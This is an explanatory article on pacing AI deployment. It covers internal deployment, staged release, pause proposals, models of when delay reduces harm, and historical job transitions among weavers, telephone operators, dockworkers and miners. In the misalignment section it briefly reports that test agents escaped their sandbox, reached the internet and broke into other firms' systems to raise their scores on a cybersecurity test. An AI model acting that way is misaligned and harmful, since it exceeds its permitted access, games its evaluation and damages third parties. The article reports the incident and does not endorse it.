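# Pacing the deployment of AI to reduce harm

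## What it means to pace the deployment of AI

Pacing the deployment of AI means deliberately slowing how quickly people put existing AI systems to use. A company can do this by holding a finished model back for a few weeks, or by letting in a few hundred users before it lets in millions. Governments have blunter tools, such as permits, taxes on use, and minimum waiting periods before anyone may use a new model for a stated purpose. Supporters expect slower deployment to reduce harm by giving workers, institutions and security teams time to prepare, and developers time to test and repair their systems. Critics reply that slowing down only delays the harm, deprives people of the benefits in the meantime, and lets less careful rivals get ahead.

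Deployment here includes a developer's use of its own model for its own work, because a model can do damage before customers have access to it. This is broader than the everyday meaning, in which a model is deployed once customers can use it.

### From the end of training to wide use

In a hypothetical example, a model's training (the long computation that sets its parameters) ends on 1 January. On 1 February the developer's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. On 1 May the developer gives access to a few dozen outside organisations it has vetted, and on 1 July to anyone with an account. Firms then spend years working the model into what they do, until most of those that could profit from it use it. This spread of a deployed technology through firms, occupations and countries is called diffusion.

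A delay can go into any of these gaps. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for one in January. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the framework says that "large-scale internal deployments" as well as external ones wait until a governance body has approved the model's safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable. Small-scale internal use can presumably start sooner. Further testing, or work on filters that block dangerous requests, lengthens the gap between February and May. Staged release lengthens the gap between May and July, because the developer admits a small group and waits before admitting the rest. Under trusted access, that gap never fully closes, since the developer keeps the model's riskier abilities for vetted users. After 1 July the developer has less control, and delay comes from licensing rules in medicine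 or law, taxes on use, or buyers' caution.

AI adoption is slow even when nobody tries to slow it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years. But he expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because such a capability takes a while to spread through society, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of his reasoning.

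Lengthening one gap can shorten a later one. A month added in January delays general release by a month only if the developer doesn't make up the time later, and firms that know what is coming can rewrite their procedures while they wait and then adopt quickly. An overhang is capability that builds up while a restraint is in place and is ready to spread all at once when the restraint ends.

### Deployment, development and bans

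In the example, everything before 1 January is development, which means training and improving models. Slowing development limits what models can do, while slowing deployment limits who uses them, for what, and how much.

The best-known attempt to slow development is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In March 2023 the Institute, a non-profit organisation working on large-scale risks, and its co-signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not ask for limits on deployment, and nine days later the Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market. In 2026 Anthropic did roughly the reverse by restricting the deployment of a finished model,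 Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations.

A ban has no schedule. In 2025 the Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported on it in its newsletter.

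*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the difference between a ban and a slower pace with one variable, the level at which a technology operates at each date. A regulator can cap the level itself, which amounts to a ban on anything above the cap, or cap how much the level may rise per period, which is a speed limit. Speed limits, and charges with the same effect, are throttles.

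Their variable can stand for development or deployment, which simplifies the mathematics but hides the fact that the two can move in opposite directions. The simplest proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, is to make companies spend all their compute (chips and the electricity to run them) on serving outside customers. Development would more or less stop, but deployment would probably jump as chips moved from training new models to running old ones. The proposal might therefore appeal more to someone worried about an AI system seizing control than to someone worried about call-centre jobs.

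Development and deployment also overlap. When the engineers in the example use their model in February to write the training code for its successor, they are deploying one model while developing another. This is now ordinary practice. In January 2026, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By the middle of the year, models were producing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A waiting period before internal use therefore slows development too. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months, during which a company could not use a new model for AI research. Customers would then probably get each model before the developer's own researchers did, which reverses the usual order.

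Company policies do not always cover both development and deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear commitment in Google DeepMind's framework to pause development when controls fall short, only a commitment to review deployment.

### Misuse, misalignment and disruption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names three dangers: misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems, and serious economic disruption. Any argument about pace involves slightly broader versions of these harms: misuse, misalignment and social disruption. Misuse occurs when people do harm with a model that works as they want it to. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and loss of control is its extreme form. Social disruption occurs when jobs, schools, courts and other institutions have to change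 faster than they can manage.

These harms begin at different points on the timeline, so a delay at one point can miss one of them altogether. Misalignment can cause harm before a model has any customers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other firms to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Delaying general release by six months would not have prevented this. Misuse mostly starts when outsiders get access, though a thief or a rogue employee can make it start sooner. Disruption comes last, as the technology spreads, and an earlier delay only postpones it.

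### When a delay reduces harm

Delaying deployment reduces harm, rather than just postponing it, only if each use becomes less harmful during the delay or if the harm depends on how fast AI is deployed.

Suppose a system reaches full use on the day of its release and then causes 100 incidents a year. Its developer can release it now or hold it for a year. During that year, the safeguards may stay the same or improve enough to halve the incident rate.

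| Choice | Incidents in the next ten calendar years | Incidents in the first ten years of use |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, same safeguards throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold one year, same safeguards | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hold one year, safeguards halve the rate | 450 | 500 |
| Release now, add the better safeguards after a year | 550 | 550 |

With unchanged safeguards, the hold prevents no incidents if it only delays the system's use. It moves the tenth year of use, and that year's 100 incidents, into year eleven. A count over ten calendar years leaves those incidents out, so the hold appears to prevent them. The count would be the same if the year of use were lost entirely, which could happen if a better model is going to replace this one on a set date regardless of the hold. There would then be 100 fewer incidents, but only because people used the system for one year less, and they would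 lose that year's benefits too. Anyone who thought the system was worth having at 100 incidents a year would be worse off.

The choice of time horizon can distort estimates of a policy's cost just as badly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory under pacing rules. Under one policy in the model, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over two years.

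Discounting, which gives later events less weight, can also make a delay seem to prevent harm that it only postpones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It multiplies harm after a delay of τ years by e^(−ρτ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, a one-year delay makes 1,000 incidents count as about 970, though all of them still happen. The model keeps the comparison fair by discounting the benefits after release by the same factor and including a yearly penalty for delay. Counting only the discounted harms would bias the comparison toward delay.

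If safeguards added during a delay halve the rate of incidents, harm per unit of use falls, and there are 500 fewer incidents over ten years of use. But if the developer could have released the system at once and added the same safeguards a year later, the total would have been 550, so the delay prevented only 50 incidents. If the model is open-weight, copies already downloaded keep the old safeguards, and the delay may have prevented nearly all 500. A delay is therefore most useful where a release is hard to reverse, and fairly little use where the developer can repair the system in service, assuming the repairs would have been made just as fast without the delay.

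Extra time reduces harm only if someone uses it to patch the software, build the filters or write the law. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this as a rate at which a harmful technology becomes beneficial. The rate stays the same or falls as the technology operates at larger scale, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. In Gan's model, part of the danger accrues with each month that an AI model of a given capability is in the world, and part with each step up in capability. Slower development adds months without removing any steps, so if safety research produces nothing, a rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research reduces the danger, the same kind of rule lowers that chance by 15 to 71 points. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments,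 because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and the wide range mostly reflects how sensitive the result is to that quantity.

Gan's laboratory keeps its current model in service while it slows down, so each extra month counts against it. A developer that holds back deployment avoids this problem for the model it is holding back, but older models and rivals' models stay in use.

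*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that speed can also matter in its own right, because people do not think, talk or learn faster when technology advances faster, and many institutions keep fixed calendars. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including human thought, nothing would turn out differently. But if the Cuban Missile Crisis had run ten times faster while people thought at their usual speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a different and far riskier course.

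*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that trouble is possible when important changes reach deployment at intervals shorter than the time needed to assess and respond to each one. Trouble is not certain, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the changes may be small.

When harm depends on how fast an AI system is deployed, how gradually it is introduced matters as well as how long it is delayed. For example, suppose a region's colleges and employers can find new work for 100 people a year, and an AI system will displace 500. If all 500 lose their jobs in one year, 400 will still be out of work at the end of it, whereas if 100 lose their jobs each year, the region can find new work for all of them without a backlog. Delaying the system for a year and then releasing it to everyone at once would still leave 400 people out of work,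 only a year later, unless the region used that year to expand its colleges.

### From a pause to pacing

The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and that developers work with policymakers on new regulators, audits and liability rules. The signatories also wanted to "give society a chance to adapt", which is an argument about speed. The proposal's weak point was the length of the pause, since the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance work would undoubtedly take longer than six months.

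The pause never happened. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that it had not been expected to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Institute counted other gains, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the US Congress.

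In 2026 the idea returned under another name, this time from inside AI companies. In June, Anthropic wrote that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, as Gizmodo reported. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In July, after that request, the word "pacing" was widely used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to pace development so that society had time "to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios. Altman was talking about development, but a slower rollout of finished models would give society that time at least as directly.

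Amodei's essay followed in September. In it, he dismisses the 2023 proposal by asking "what would you do with the extra time?", which is the first half of the test above. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, but that researchers can learn a great deal from those of 2026, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all, especially under a plan from the head of the company then leading the field.

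By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation that included speed limits, while still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research should be paused as soon as possible, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that a year or two would not be enough.

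## What fast and slow transitions cost workers in the past

If speed itself does harm, workers in fast transitions should have lost more than workers in slow ones. A clean test would compare two groups of similar workers who received the same help, with the same technology introduced quickly for one group and slowly for the other. No historical episode provides such a test. In the best-studied cases speed varied, but so did the workers' skills, local economic conditions and the aid available.

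The speed of a transition is also hard to define, because a technology can take decades to spread across a country and still remove the jobs in any one town overnight. Workers can take longer to find new occupations than the technology took to arrive.

### Weavers in industrial Britain

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. It had about 100,000 by 1833. Hand-loom weaving of cotton grew in the meantime, because machines had made yarn cheap and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. About 240,000 people did this work in the 1820s, and fewer than 50,000 were left by 1850, 65 years after Cartwright's patent.

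The weavers suffered even though the transition was slow. In *The Age of Revolution*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm put the average weekly wage of a hand-loom weaver in Bolton at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and 5.5 shillings around 1830. Falling prices after the Napoleonic Wars offset only part of the later drop.

Most of the fall in hand weavers' earnings came before there were enough power looms to explain it. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers crowded into the trade. Power looms then kept earnings from recovering. The slow transition may even have made things worse, since people kept taking up hand weaving for decades after the power loom was invented.

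Wages stagnated well beyond weaving. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in his 2009 article *Engels' Pause* that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages caught up later in the century. Allen's explanation is that new machinery raised the return on capital, so profits took a growing share of income, and wages followed only after decades of investment out of those profits. A price index constructed by the economic historian Gregory Clark gives a larger rise in real wages, so the length and depth of the pause are in dispute. The effect of the speed of industrialisation is also hard to isolate, because Britain industrialised during a long war and a population boom, and there is no comparable case that industrialised at a different speed.

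The weavers got very little help. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808 and again in the 1830s, and a royal commission that reported in 1841 offered almost no remedy. They could fall back on poor relief, which Parliament had made harsher in 1834. Many of their children went into the factories, while older weavers tended to stay at their looms.

### Telephone operators

The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges took decades nationally but was abrupt in each city. Inventors developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, started replacing its operators only in the late 1910s (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, 2021). Dials were on 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchanges were replaced in 1978. For years the machines were no cheaper or better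 than people, and AT&T turned to them when its networks grew too complicated for manual switchboards. Concern for the operators had little to do with the delay.

In a typical small city, engineers spent two or three years preparing and then moved every subscriber to the new equipment in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these switches from company records and local newspapers. Of the 2,845 cities they studied, all with 100,000 people or fewer, 261 had switched by 1940. The order in which cities switched was partly luck. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939.

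They followed about 27,000 women already working as operators from one census to the next, using genealogists' online family trees because women who married usually changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

Up to ten years after a city switched, its operators were 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job than operators in cities that had not switched. That is a reduction of about a third, since most operators left within a decade anyway. Women who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect for younger operators was smaller and uncertain. Among women who were still working, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less, and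 they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Young women who entered the labour market later fared much better. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent at once, which removed about 2 percent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant jobs replaced most of the lost operator jobs. The restaurant jobs paid less, and the average pay of young women's occupations fell by about 1 percent. These estimates are imprecise. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs, and the wage data are consistent with changes of up to 10 percent in either direction.

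Displaced telephone operators received mostly informal help. Telephone companies moved some women to other posts or to exchanges in other cities, and asked local businesses to hire the rest. In 1933 the government's Women's Bureau reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later 51 of them were working again, 18 for the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

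### Chinese imports after 2000

The standard example of a fast shock is the surge in American imports from China, which tripled within a few years of China joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists often treat such a surge as a stand-in for rapid automation, because cheap imports and cheap machines both displace particular workers while lowering prices for everyone else.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Because a slump in American demand could cut both imports and jobs, they predicted each area's exposure from China's sales to other rich countries. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. In a later article with Daron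 Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that Chinese import competition had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song then used social security records to follow individuals. They found that between 1992 and 2007 the average worker in an exposed industry earned half a year's pay less in total than workers in unexposed industries (summarised in Lehr and Restrepo, 2024, *Optimal Gradualism*). Low-wage workers lost the most, while better-paid workers often left manufacturing without losing much income.

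In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for people who lose their jobs to imports. *The China Syndrome* found that government transfers of all kinds rose by about $58 per person for every $1,000 of extra imports per worker, but only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Disability, medical and retirement benefits accounted for far more.

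The import surge levelled off around 2010, but the damage lasted. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors report that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered by 2019, mostly because people who had been too young to work during the surge took jobs in services. Most of the former factory workers neither took those jobs nor moved away. As with the telephone operators, the recovery came through new workers, and many of the displaced ones did not share in it.

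For comparison, Lehr and Restrepo use the slower automation of routine jobs, such as clerical and production work. They cite Guido Matias Cortes's finding that Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 earned 16 percent less by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. If that gap grew steadily over the 22 years, the lost earnings add up to well over a year's pay, more than the average loss for workers in industries exposed to Chinese competition.

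That comparison understates the harm of the fast shock, however, because Chinese firms undercut only some of the products in an exposed industry, and many of its workers lost nothing. When Lehr and Restrepo use a model to estimate the effect on displaced workers alone, the fast shock turns out to be worse. Chinese competition lowered those workers' welfare by 9.5 to 12 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the automation of routine jobs. Speed may not explain the whole gap, because the two shocks also differed in the kind of work they affected and in how far they pushed wages down. Lehr and Restrepo also use the model to calculate temporary taxes that would have eased both transitions, and a slower timetable for Colombia's 1990 tariff cuts.

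### Docks and coal mines that negotiated the pace

Nobody set the pace of these changes with the workers in mind. But unions and employers did try to control how fast people lost their jobs on the docks of the US West Coast and in the coal mines of the Ruhr in western Germany.

In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping companies, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers won the right to bring in machines and to drop work rules that had kept gangs large and loads small. In return, they paid a fund about $5 million a year for five and a half years. Fully registered longshoremen got protection from layoffs, a guaranteed weekly income if machines left them short of hours, and about $7,900 when they retired after 25 years of service. Casual and partly registered men got no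 such guarantee.

The 1960 agreement slowed the loss of jobs while letting the machines in faster. Before it, the union had used its work rules to hold mechanisation back. Afterwards, the union let the registered workforce shrink mainly through retirement. Fully registered men did well, but they were also lucky. Cargo grew so much in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the income guarantee never had to pay out. No comparable ports had the same boom without an agreement, so nobody can say how much the agreement contributed to the good outcome. By 1971 containers were spreading quickly, and the longshoremen struck for 134 days over issues that included control of container work.

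Coal mining in the Ruhr took sixty years to wind down. West German hard-coal mining employed about 600,000 people in 1957, most of them in the Ruhr, and the last pit closed in December 2018. From the late 1960s a single company, Ruhrkohle, owned most of the mines. It moved miners from closing pits to open ones, paid for retraining, and let underground workers leave from around age 50 with adjustment payments that lasted until their pensions began. The principle was that no miner should become unemployed because a pit had closed. Keeping uncompetitive mines open for that long cost the public well over €100 billion in subsidies.

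British mining shrank much more abruptly after the miners' strike of 1984–85. The National Coal Board had more than 200,000 employees before the strike, and the industry had fewer than 20,000 when the government privatised it ten years later. Redundant miners received payments, often £1,000 for each year of service in the mid-1980s, but many mining towns had little other work. Studying the coalfields in the 1990s, Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill found that unemployment figures missed most of the damage because many men had left the labour force, many of them on sickness benefits. In a 2007 follow-up, they and Ryan Powell estimated that new jobs had replaced only about 60 percent of the mining jobs that men had lost since the early 1980s.

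The contrast only partly supports going slowly, because the Ruhr's miners also had far better aid, from a company that could offer them work at another pit. The gradual closure protected miners better than it protected the towns or the young people who might once have become miners. When the last mine closed, unemployment in the Ruhr was still well above the German average.

The timing of job losses within each country also complicates the contrast. West German mining employment roughly halved in the ten years after 1957, a faster decline than any the industry went through later. Britain's National Coal Board cut its workforce from about 700,000 to under 300,000 between 1957 and 1970, which was more jobs than it cut after the strike, though a smaller proportion. Neither decline led to unemployment on the scale of the British coalfields in the 1980s, because other employers were short of workers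 in the 1960s and miners who lost their jobs could usually find new ones.

### Skills that older workers cannot transfer

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) offer a more general explanation for why younger people adapt while older ones lose out. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, they ask why labour markets adjust to some technologies within a decade or two and to others only over a working lifetime. They compare American manufacturing after 1900, when factories adopted electricity and the assembly line, with information and communication technology after 1980.

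One study scored occupations in two periods, manufacturing after 1900 and computing after 1980, by the share of their workers in industries that used the new technology heavily. It then followed men's employment in those occupations for about forty years. After 1900, the exposed occupations grew quickly, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in the exposed occupations rose within ten years, but employment did not start to follow until after 2000, and in the end it grew only half as much. Almost all of that growth came from men under 30. Younger men's employment response was 21 percent larger than older men's in the manufacturing period and 124 percent larger in the computing period.

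They attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a technology rewards differ from the skills most people already have. When a new technology raises demand for certain work and experienced workers elsewhere can do it, they move in, the jobs fill quickly, and pay hardly changes. If they can't do it, pay rises and stays high. High pay draws young people into the right training, and employment then grows only as fast as young workers replace old ones.

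Adão and colleagues measured how much manual, routine and cognitive work each occupation involved. The occupations that gained from computing differed much more from the rest of the economy in this mix of work than those that had gained from manufacturing. Among occupations exposed to computing, those with unusual skill requirements also added fewer workers and raised pay more than those with ordinary ones. This comparison is better evidence than the one between two centuries because the technology and the era are the same. The researchers had no good records of what each job involved in 1900, so they assumed that occupations ranked on these measures much as they did in 1980.

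Adão and colleagues also built a model in which about one worker in 36 leaves the labour force each year and is replaced by a young one. If older workers cannot switch at all, the model reproduces the computing period, and people already working when the technology arrives live through only half of the eventual shift in employment. They live through nearly all of it if skills transfer easily, which reproduces the manufacturing period. Rival explanations fit less well. If computers had just spread slowly, pay would have risen slowly too. Cheaper schooling in the early 1900s could explain why young men moved into factory work, but not why older men did. Adão and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that skills account for the whole difference.

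A slow transition in their sense is bad because the gains take longer to arrive and go mostly to later generations. If older workers became fairly responsive to pay, instead of not responding at all, the welfare loss from the slow adjustment would be about a third smaller. The transition is slow because workers' skills don't transfer, which makes the workers slow to adjust. Neither the computing period nor the manufacturing period shows what would have happened if the same technology had arrived at a different pace, so the first isn't evidence that gradual change is painful, and the second isn't evidence that rapid change is harmless.

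In the model, young people would benefit from a delay because they could use the time to choose different training, provided they knew what was coming, which the model assumes. Older workers would gain much less unless somebody retrained them. In a version of the model where some of them retrain, the transition speeds up. Adão and colleagues leave open whether artificial intelligence will resemble manufacturing or computing in this respect.

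### How much of the loss was due to speed

Most of these studies were designed to measure a shock's effect on workers, so they compare exposed workers with unexposed ones. To measure the effect of speed, a study would have to compare workers exposed quickly with workers exposed slowly.

| Comparison | Does speed vary? | What else varies |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in cities that switched and cities that did not | No, nearly every switch was abrupt | Little, after matching |
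| Areas more and less exposed to Chinese imports | Only together with the size of the shock | Local industries |
| Chinese imports and routine-job automation | Yes | Type of work, size of the wage cut |
| Manufacturing after 1900 and computing after 1980 | Mainly in how fast workers moved | Skills, schooling, era |
| Ruhr and British coalfields | Yes | Aid, subsidies, other jobs available |
| West Coast docks before and after 1960 | Yes, but machines spread faster after the deal | Aid, growth in trade |

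The telephone study has the cleanest comparison in the table, but it has the least to do with speed. It still offers a hint, because some cities switched much later than others. Lowell, for example, kept its manual exchange about fourteen years longer than Lawrence. If waiting had helped local economies prepare, the cities that switched later should have coped better. Feigenbaum and Gross estimated the effects separately by decade and found no such trend among young women entering work. However, these women's employment had held up in the early cities too, so there was little room for improvement.

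The state of the economy did matter. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the telephone exchange switched to dial, even though the switch was just as sudden elsewhere. Together with the coal closures of the 1960s, this suggests that the number of other jobs available can matter as much as the pace of the losses. Delaying layoffs until after a recession could therefore do more good than a longer delay that ends during one.

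Slow change did not protect everyone. Hand-loom weavers sank into poverty over decades, and workers in routine jobs fell steadily behind after 1985. In an early version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) note that research on declining occupations generally finds that workers lost earnings and jobs, including in cases less sudden than the one they study. A gradual decline can also hide the danger from newcomers. The number of operators in the American telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even as AT&T was replacing them. Most of the women who joined in those years probably did not plan to stay long, so they risked less than a weaver's apprentice did.

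Turnover may be the best guide to when a slower pace helps. According to AT&T's internal memos, as many as 40 percent of telephone operators left each year. If a workforce loses people at that rate and nobody replaces them, 78 percent have gone after three years, close to the 80 percent cut that AT&T expected from dial equipment in large cities. With three years' notice and temporary staff to keep the switchboards going, an exchange could have cut most of those jobs without dismissing many people. The women who stayed would have been the older ones with careers to lose, the group Feigenbaum and Gross found was hit hardest.

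Other workers leave their jobs far more slowly than telephone operators did. To match the observed losses, Lehr and Restrepo had to assume that only 2.7 percent of displaced routine workers moved to unaffected work each year, and only 1.8 percent of workers displaced by Chinese imports. At those rates, a three-year delay would give about 8 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second time to move. Ordinary turnover would take decades to do what it could have done in three years at a telephone exchange. The Ruhr's transition took roughly that long, and its miners still needed early pensions and jobs at other pits.

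## How a slower transition can lower adjustment costs

A simple calculation can isolate the effect of speed, which no historical transition does. Suppose machines take over the jobs of one million workers, and training programmes can move 100,000 of them into new work each year. If the jobs disappear evenly over ten years, nobody waits for a training place. If they disappear over five years, 200,000 people a year need the 100,000 places. The queue reaches 500,000 at the end of year five and takes another five years to clear, for a total of 2.5 million worker-years of waiting. If the jobs disappear over two years, the queue reaches 800,000 and the total rises to 4 million worker-years.

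| Jobs disappear over | Longest queue, 100,000 places a year | Total wait, 100,000 places a year | Total wait, 200,000 places a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | None | None | None |
| Five years | 500,000 people | 2.5 million worker-years | None |
| Two years | 800,000 people | 4 million worker-years | 1.5 million worker-years |

With N workers, c training places a year and job losses spread evenly over T years, the total wait is

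(N / 2) × (N / c − T)

as long as T is shorter than N/c, the time it takes to retrain everyone. With 100,000 places, each extra year saves 500,000 worker-years of waiting. At ten years there is no waiting left to save, and going slower still would gain nothing.

With 100,000 places a year, the last worker starts a new job in year ten at any of these speeds. Slower deployment lets people spend more of the wait in their old jobs instead of out of work, which is better for them and can be better for the economy too. Suppose a machine costs $40,000 a year and does the work of someone who earns $50,000. The firm saves $10,000 a year. But if the worker then sits idle, the economy is spending $40,000 a year to replace labour that goes to waste. Unless the worker values the free time highly, the economy gains from the machine only once the worker has something else useful to do.

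Doubling the number of training places would remove the five-year queue, just as doubling the time would. Enough notice would also remove it if people used that notice to retrain. If the two-year wave of job losses began eight years after an announcement, and 100,000 people a year retrained while still in their old jobs, only 200,000 would be left to retrain during the wave and nobody would wait.

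The example leaves out pay, savings, lost output and people who give up. Three economic models cover some of these, but none covers all.

### People who give up waiting

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, a paper published by the Inter-American Development Bank, models AI adoption when some displaced workers leave the labour force for good. AI eventually takes over a fixed share of jobs, 35 percent in the main calibration, whatever the speed. Adoption follows an S-curve whose steepness is κ, and job losses peak at a yearly rate of

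ī × κ / 4

where ī is the share of jobs that AI eventually takes over. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the peak. At κ = 0.15, adoption needs about 29 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of its final extent, and at the peak 1.3 percent of the workforce loses a job each year. At κ = 1, it needs a little over four years, and the peak rate is almost 9 percent.

Each year, a fifth of the people in the queue complete their retraining and find new work. Others give up, at the rate

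μ = μ₀ + α₁q − α₂w

where q is the number of new arrivals divided by the number who retrain, w is the wage in the jobs people are retraining for, and μ₀, α₁ and α₂ are constants. (The rate cannot fall below zero.) More people give up when arrivals outpace retraining or when the new jobs pay badly. Fast adoption causes both, because it sends a crowd of people into the queue and then a crowd of retrained workers into a fixed set of tasks.

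The slow transition ends with 93.2 percent of the working-age population in the labour force, compared with 85.3 percent for the fast one. Wages in the jobs that AI cannot do are lower under fast adoption for the first 33 years and higher after that, because fewer people compete for those jobs. Comparing only wages in year 50 would therefore make the fast transition look better, despite its smaller labour force.

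The difference in the labour force comes entirely from the equation for giving up. A fifth of the queue retrains each year, however long the queue gets, so retraining is not scarce in the way it is in the opening example. If people gave up at a constant rate μ, the share of the population that left for good would be ī × μ / (ρ + μ), where ρ is the retraining rate, and the speed of the transition would not affect it. The measure of crowding, q, is also odd because, for a given number of arrivals, it falls as the queue gets longer. It therefore tracks how fast the queue is growing more than how long people wait.

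People plausibly leave the labour force faster when their prospects are worse, and many men in the British coalfields did leave it. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Levy Yeyati loosely checks the response to low wages against evidence on Chinese imports, and leaves measuring the response to crowding for later work.

In the calibration, the best speed is κ = 0.36, at which adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in about twelve years. Even at that speed, about 11 percent of the population eventually leaves the labour force. Levy Yeyati argues that the market would go faster, because a firm that automates does not bear the effects of the crowding it causes in everyone else's queue. The market speed in the calibration is 0.90, or about five years, but that figure is only illustrative. Levy Yeyati's own range for AI adoption, based on business surveys, is 0.3 to 0.6. That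 range includes the best speed, so the calibration doesn't show that firms are currently adopting AI too fast.

The best speed also depends on the penalty for leaving the labour force, which is added to lost output to represent worse health, lost skills and lost social insurance. Levy Yeyati sets it at five times the penalty for unemployment. That may be about right for someone of 40 but too high for someone of 62 who was about to retire. In a companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), older workers also give up more often and complete retraining less often.

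Levy Yeyati calculates that total labour income over a century is only 0.7 percent higher under slow adoption than under fast adoption. This total includes only the pay of people in work that AI cannot do, so it omits the wages of people still in their old jobs, which are much of what a slower transition preserves.

### A temporary tax on machines

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a new machine or a cheap import can do certain jobs, and its cost falls each year. The people in those jobs keep working rather than queue for other work, but employers will pay them no more than the machine or import costs, so their pay falls too. Each year a few of them move to unaffected jobs, at rates that match the historical losses, and young people who enter unaffected jobs replace another 2 percent.

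A tax on the machine raises its price, and so raises the pay of anyone competing with it. The government shares the revenue equally among all households. The best tax rate at each date is

τ = Σ (ℓw / m) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w / ∂ln k)

with one term for each group of workers. The first factor is the group's total wages, ℓw, divided by total spending on the machines, m. The second is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person, where χ is the social value of the dollar. The third is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when the number of machines, k, rises by 1 percent.

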